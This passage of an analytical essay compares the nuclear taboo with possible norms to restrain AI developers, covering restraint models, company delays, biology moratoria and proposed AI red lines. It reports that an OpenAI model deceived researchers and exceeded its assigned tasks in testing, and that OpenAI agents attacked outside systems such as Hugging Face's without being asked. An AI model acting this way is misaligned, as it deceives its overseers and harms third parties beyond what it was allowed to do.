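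Azodi argues that the United States held back because a nuclear attack on a much weaker country that did not threaten its survival would have been disproportionate. It would have lost the United States allies and brought condemnation that far outweighed any military gain. He adds that Iran fought as if nuclear use was not a realistic possibility, and that no public evidence suggests its leaders thought otherwise. This second point is less secure, because Saddam Hussein also fought in 1991 although he had privately predicted a nuclear attack. A government fighting for its survival might make the same choices whether or not it feared a nuclear attack.

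Other commentators worried more about the decision-makers in Washington than about Iran's calculations. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that can lead to unwise nuclear use. If they are right, the public's moral beliefs offer little protection, and restraint depends on whether other officials can stop the president.

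### Whether the norm is eroding

People disagree about what to make of this talk. The Annahar article says that nuclear weapons are no longer taboo because of the war. bne IntelliNews' *Warning of potential nuclear risk in Iran echoes Putin’s Ukraine war rhetoric* (2026) links Sacks's warning to the growing number of nuclear threats since 2022. Tannenwald worries that both the threats and the constant discussion of nuclear scenarios may make nuclear use seem normal. If people have to keep affirming the taboo, they also no longer take it for granted.

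But most people who raised nuclear use in public in 2026 treated it as an outcome to avoid. Sacks called it "truly catastrophic" and cited the danger as a reason to end the war. About thirty Democrats in Congress asked the administration to disclose the nature of Israel's nuclear programme because they feared nuclear use. In 1953, by contrast, Eisenhower's advisers discussed it as a way to win. The 2026 warnings suggest that the burden of proof still lies with anyone who proposes using nuclear weapons. Karaganov is an exception to this pattern, and the Pentagon's review of limited nuclear options may produce others.

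Charli Carpenter argues in *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025) that the taboo remains strong. Her research group has found that the share of Americans who think nuclear use violates international law has held steady at 83 per cent since 2017, despite the new threats. Carpenter also cites experiments in which information about the law or the weapons' inhumane effects made people less willing to support nuclear use.

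A steady 83 per cent is good evidence that this belief has not eroded, but it does not show that the taboo is stronger than ever. People also sometimes support what they condemn, as her own earlier experiment on bombing a city showed. Schwartz, who denies that there is a taboo, could accept the figure without changing his mind.

The condemnation of Russia is better evidence of the taboo's strength, because it came from governments that had something to lose by annoying Moscow, and because Russia changed what it said in response. World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* takes this hopeful view. People have no occasion to defend a norm that nobody breaks or threatens to break. However, Russia also learned that it could make nuclear threats for years without suffering much for the threats alone, and it was still making them in October 2026.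 Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argues that Putin wants to coerce others, not fight a nuclear war. The norm against threatening may therefore have weakened even if the norm against use has not.

The absence of nuclear use in Ukraine and Iran adds little to the argument, because two more wars cannot show whether the norm is strong, fairly weak or non-existent. If each war carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear use, the probability of no use in Paul's ten wars would be 11 per cent, and adding Ukraine and Iran would lower it only to 7 per cent.

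### The ban treaty and the Nobel Peace Prize

Some governments and campaigners have tried to strengthen the norm. The UN adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and it took effect in 2021. It bans its members from using, threatening to use or possessing nuclear weapons. Tannenwald says it wrote the norm against use into law. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty binds only countries without nuclear weapons. Like the General Assembly's 1961 resolution, it works by making the nuclear powers defend their position.

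In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned "any and all nuclear threats", explicit or implicit and whatever the circumstances, without naming Russia. A general condemnation is harder to dismiss as Western propaganda, which matters if the aim is to persuade countries that distrust NATO. But it also condemns NATO's deterrence and Russia's threats over Ukraine equally, and a government condemned for every form of deterrence has less reason to give up the most dangerous form. Tannenwald's distinction between explicit and background threats would allow critics to single out the threats that do the most damage, although nuclear states would then argue that their own threats are acceptable.

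The 2024 Nobel Peace Prize went to Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Norwegian Nobel Committee credited the survivors with helping to build the nuclear taboo and warned that it was under pressure. The award reflects the committee's concern but does not show that the norm is strong. The survivors' testimony may still reduce support for nuclear use in a way that a treaty cannot, because vivid detail lowered that support in Koch and Wells's research. The survivors, whose average age is now over 85, can supply such detail from memory.

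## AI developers: shared danger and the case for cultivated norms

AI developers compete with one another, but a catastrophe would harm all of them, including the one who caused it. One could argue that self-interest is therefore enough to restrain them without a norm. Executives who believed that a new system might kill everyone would not build it, because they would die too. The nuclear record gives this argument some support, since fear of a wider war weighed even on Eisenhower, who wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

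Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a promise of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But a company can take the danger seriously and keep going. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic used the leaked prospectus for its stock market debut both to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and to lay out a path to a valuation of more than two trillion dollars.

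### Self-interest among competitors

A few changes adapt the model above to this case, again with invented numbers. A developer would gain g by building a system that has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, which would cost the developer L. Each of n rivals has a probability a of building an equally dangerous system anyway. Suppose that the first such system settles whether the catastrophe happens. Holding back then helps only if no rival goes ahead, which has probability (1 − a)^n. If building the system also carries a moral cost m, the developer refrains when

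g < m + pL(1 − a)^n

Let p = 0.1, L = 100, a = 0.3 and m = 3.

| Rivals | Chance that none of them goes ahead | Term for prudence | Moral cost | Gain at which the developer goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 3 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 3 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 3.4 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 3 | 4.7 |

With five rivals, a catastrophe would be as bad for the developer as it would be with none, but the developer's self-interested reason for restraint is only one sixth as strong. Its moral reason does not depend on what rivals do, and now accounts for most of its restraint.

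This result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger comes only once. If every dangerous system carries its own risk, a developer who holds back removes some danger whatever the others do. Each rival then has a 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 chance of causing the catastrophe, and the term for prudence with five rivals is 10 × 0.97^5, or about 8.6. So self-interest should deter developers fairly well from carelessness that adds to the total risk, such as releasing AI agents onto other people's computers, but much less from being the first to build something they think a rival will build next year.

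A developer may also underestimate p. If it puts the danger at 0.02, prudence is worth only 2 to it, even without rivals. With more developers, at least one is more likely to make this mistake. If each of six has a 20 per cent chance of underestimating the danger badly enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and it applies even if every developer is sincere and wants to survive.

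Nuclear states have a tradition of non-use to protect, but AI developers have no comparable record of restraint. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, describes how people might all privately agree that a race is mad while nobody wants to be the one who urges caution.

### When fear of catastrophe is a reason to build

Fear of catastrophe can even lead a developer to keep building AI. RogerDearnaley explained why in the LessWrong discussion started by *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose Anthropic thinks things have about an 80 per cent chance of going right if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet.

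Whether it is a bad bet depends on how much a general slowdown would help and how likely a developer is to bring one about by stopping. Suppose a slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, and a developer that stops alone has a probability x of causing one. The chance of a good outcome if it stops is then 0.6 + 0.35x. A developer certain to stay ahead by continuing should stop only if x is above 57 per cent. If it has only an even chance of staying ahead, continuing gives a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome, and it should stop if x is above 29 per cent. The case for continuing therefore depends on a developer's confidence that it is both safer than its rivals and able to beat them. Several companies can believe this about themselves at once, but most of them must be wrong.

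Anthropic evidently thinks x is low. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. That may be true, but each of the other companies could say the same.

The argument has the same structure as the humanitarian case for small nuclear weapons. In both, concern about a terrible outcome becomes a reason to do what people feared, because the alternative looks worse. A norm that forbade the act outright would block this reasoning even when it was correct, and a developer that really was much safer than its rivals would then make matters worse by obeying the norm.

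### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's shelved model

Two companies held back in the autumn of 2026. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to better secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was willing to extend it if necessary.

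Most of these reasons are prudential. A stolen or badly aligned model could do great harm, and theft would also give Anthropic's product to a competitor. But Amodei added that the company had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". That phrase resembles "because of who we are", a kind of reasoning Tannenwald lists as a sign of a taboo. It appeared in a public essay, though, where companies have good reason to sound principled.

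Anthropic's reputation and the prospect of regulation also gave it reasons to act. It had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and pressure for new restrictions was building in Washington. In the same essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation and described the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believed in the principles behind that legislation. The wish to influence the law is therefore a stated motive.

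The size of the sacrifice also matters, because restraint that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence about motives. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. Even so, dangerous capabilities would be postponed by perhaps a fifteenth of the length of the delay, mainly because research continues in the meantime.

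Both judgments can be true, since a company can lose sales by releasing a product late even if the technology hardly slows. But RogerDearnaley noted that OpenAI had slowed by a similar amount that autumn because of its own safety problems, which would have reduced what Anthropic lost by waiting. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose a sham, but nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the delay was real.

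OpenAI gave up more visible plans. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks during testing. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

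Ordinary commercial caution could have led OpenAI to the same decision, since a model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. The bar resembles a rule in that a model either clears it or does not, but OpenAI set the bar itself. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The timing makes the motive even harder to judge. News of the cancellation came on 28 September, and the next day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report is the closest thing to a private record in either case, and it is evidence against the executives having internalized a norm. But it describes earlier conduct, so the company may have become more careful after being frightened or embarrassed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also postponed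 its stock market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions". If lack of readiness was the real reason, that was a costlier step than delaying a model.

Both companies cited the danger of the specific system they were deciding about. A private refusal on moral grounds would have been clearer evidence of a norm, but neither decision was one.

### Recruits in place of allies

Amodei explains the spread of safety practices more by shame and esteem than by shared danger. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

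Skilled employees constrain AI executives much as allies constrained Eisenhower, because an executive who doesn't share their scruples can still fear losing the employees. Some also leave over safety. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns days before Amodei's first essay on slowing down. It is not known whether the resignation influenced the essay.

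Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but warns that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice merely to fit in, which gives other companies a false idea of how much recruits care. A norm can begin with insincere support. The Soviet campaign against the bomb was partly cynical but still helped create a real stigma. But a norm that people only profess can collapse quickly once they discover how few of them believe in it.

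Mowshowitz's larger objection is that a company has more influence on its rivals' practices when it leads. In his view, the race to the top therefore requires the company to race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) and encourages its rivals to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", though he thinks a company can also have some influence from behind. The practices that spread this way are also those a leading company can adopt without losing its lead. A refusal to build the most dangerous systems at all would be much harder to spread through recruitment, because the company that refused would no longer be the leader.

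### Two norms that biologists made

The nuclear norm grew slowly out of diplomacy, radioactive fallout and decades of protest. People who want a norm for AI could try to create one deliberately, as biologists have twice tried to do in their own field.

The first attempt concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from cancer-causing animal viruses. Berg had already put off an experiment of his own. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for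 much American biology, issued guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. It later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not occur.

The moratorium came quickly and worked with no law at the start. But the biologists worried that the research might be dangerous, not that it was wrong in itself, and they stopped worrying about most of it when the evidence changed. They also gave up little, since the moratorium lasted seven months and few companies had money at stake. A scientist who broke it would have had trouble publishing the result. In the model, prudence works best when g is small and nearly everyone expects rivals to hold back, and both conditions held here.

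Mirror life is a stricter case. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators, and so spread through people, animals and plants. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues argued that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling new evidence shows that they would be safe. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave the work up. The scientists thought it would take at least another decade to make one.

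The rule against mirror life is well suited to being a norm. It forbids creating a living mirror organism but allows research on mirror-image molecules, some of which may make useful drugs, so it preserves most of the benefits. Nobody had yet built a business or a career on creating such organisms.

Mirror life also supports the view that shared danger can produce restraint without an established norm. The people who proposed the prohibition cited the shared danger, and some of them made personal sacrifices even though no tradition or stigma enforced it. Shared danger may be enough when the gain is modest and the danger is plain to experts. But this restraint has not yet been tested by anyone who strongly wanted a mirror bacterium.

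### Candidates for a forbidden act in AI

Goldstein and colleagues (2023), writing about AI, cite the nuclear taboo as a historical precedent. In *How viable is international arms control for military AI?*, Matthijs Maas (2019) draws on the nuclear case to argue that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once they are built into institutions, and that organised groups of experts can do much to bring this about.

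The nuclear norm had several advantages. The forbidden act is easy to name, an explosion is hard to hide, people find the results horrifying, and campaigners kept describing them. Proposed norms for AI have campaigners but mostly lack the other advantages, and it has proved harder to find an act that people can recognise and condemn.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The organisers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human permission. A ban on the first is a good candidate for a norm because it covers a specific act, builds on an existing stigma, and requires AI companies to give up almost nothing. It would do little to slow the race among those companies, because they could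 continue nearly all of their current work.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The proposal addresses the race directly, but AI systems become more capable by degrees, so no single training run would stand out as the forbidden one, and the first clear breach might itself be the catastrophe the prohibition was meant to prevent.

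The word "superintelligence" has since become harder to use. Basu reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. He seems to have wanted a grander name, but the order could hurt the campaign to prohibit superintelligence, because a ban sounds absurd if the term includes a tax office's chatbot. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" set the bomb apart from ordinary arms. Using one name for ordinary and feared AI could remove that kind of distinction, as Dulles wanted to do for the bomb.

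On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the broader principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in a statement that month that Britain would seek agreement on it through its 2027 G20 presidency. Few people would openly defend the opposite, which is a promising start for a norm. But people can lose control gradually, by approving more and more of what a system suggests, without anyone doing anything that looks like a violation. Maas had already argued that promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI offer little assurance, because many such systems will remain prone to accidents that their operators cannot prevent.

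Amodei's second essay contains a narrower possibility. He thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI systems build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He admits that using AI to improve AI covers a wide range of work, starting with routine coding, so he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a waiting period of 14 days.

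| Candidate | How clear is the forbidden act? | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear weapons | Fairly clear | Seldom, because command systems are secret |
| No superintelligence | Clear in name, without an agreed threshold | Perhaps only when it was too late |
| Humans keep control | Vague | Only gradually, and people would dispute it |
| A waiting period before AI research | Clear, once a rule defines which models count | Only with access to the company |
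| No living mirror organisms | Clear | Yes if the maker publishes, no if the maker works in secret |

Schelling would probably have liked the waiting period because a number of days, though arbitrary, is easy to remember, and people can tell whether a company kept to it. The waiting period would also do more than Anthropic's delay in pretraining. Lifland estimates that 14 days, if maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer period would postpone it by about two months. But crowds probably wouldn't protest if a company waited 50 days instead of 60. The rule might gain moral force only if people came to find it repugnant for machines to build machines that nobody understands, which is what the rule guards against.

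Stigma usually needs harm that people can picture. For AI, the closest example so far is an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, and urges every company to behave as if it had caused it. This is a sensible way to start a norm because it treats one company's failure as a breach of something all the companies share. But hacked servers have not frightened the public as fallout in milk did. A worse incident might, and the hope is to establish the norm before one happens.

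### Whether norms can work without law

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. As written, this is close to a norm, but Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Companies can hardly break rules they write themselves, so the accord gives outsiders little to condemn. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

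Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that monitoring without the force of government does not work at all. Amodei compares the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has admitted to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the state requires it. He argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose Enron's fraud.

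Karpf also says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that a man truly worried would have put off going public. The decision to go public is some evidence about Amodei's priorities, but the benefit to Anthropic does little to discredit the proposals themselves. The Soviet Union and many non-nuclear states also had selfish reasons for promoting the stigma on the bomb, and a norm often needs somebody with an interest in spreading it. The danger is that the interested party also decides what the norm forbids, which the Soviet government could not do alone.

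Time is a more serious difficulty, because the stigma on the bomb took years to form. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned AI swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. The Asilomar biologists needed only months to establish their norm, but they were few and the moratorium denied them little that they wanted.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how long a norm would have to last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A norm among a few American companies might hold for that long. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international agreement. If he is right, American companies bound by a norm of their own would eventually lose the lead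 to developers who did not share it. Lifland would also let governments block dangerous models. He expects problems with this, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

Amodei agrees that law is necessary. He asks for mandatory testing and for a government power to block training runs, and he says that some agreements among companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government support. The debate is therefore about whether norms add anything to law, since hardly anyone in it defends them as a substitute.

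Norms probably support the law in at least two ways. Legislators have to want a law before they pass it, and the 1963 test ban followed years of public revulsion at fallout. Laws also leave room for interpretation, especially when an agency has to judge whether an AI system is too dangerous, and engineers are more likely to report what they know if they think evasion is shameful rather than clever. In the model of a developer's choice, a fine reduces the gain from going ahead only to the extent that inspectors are likely to catch the company, whereas a moral aversion applies even when nobody is watching.

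Inspection could in turn help the norm. No one needed permission to see whether countries were keeping to the nuclear taboo, but outsiders can't see when a company skips a waiting period or trains a forbidden model. Unless evaluators can look inside companies and publish what they find without the companies' consent, developers will have to guess whether their rivals are holding back, and a developer that guesses they aren't has less reason to hold back itself.
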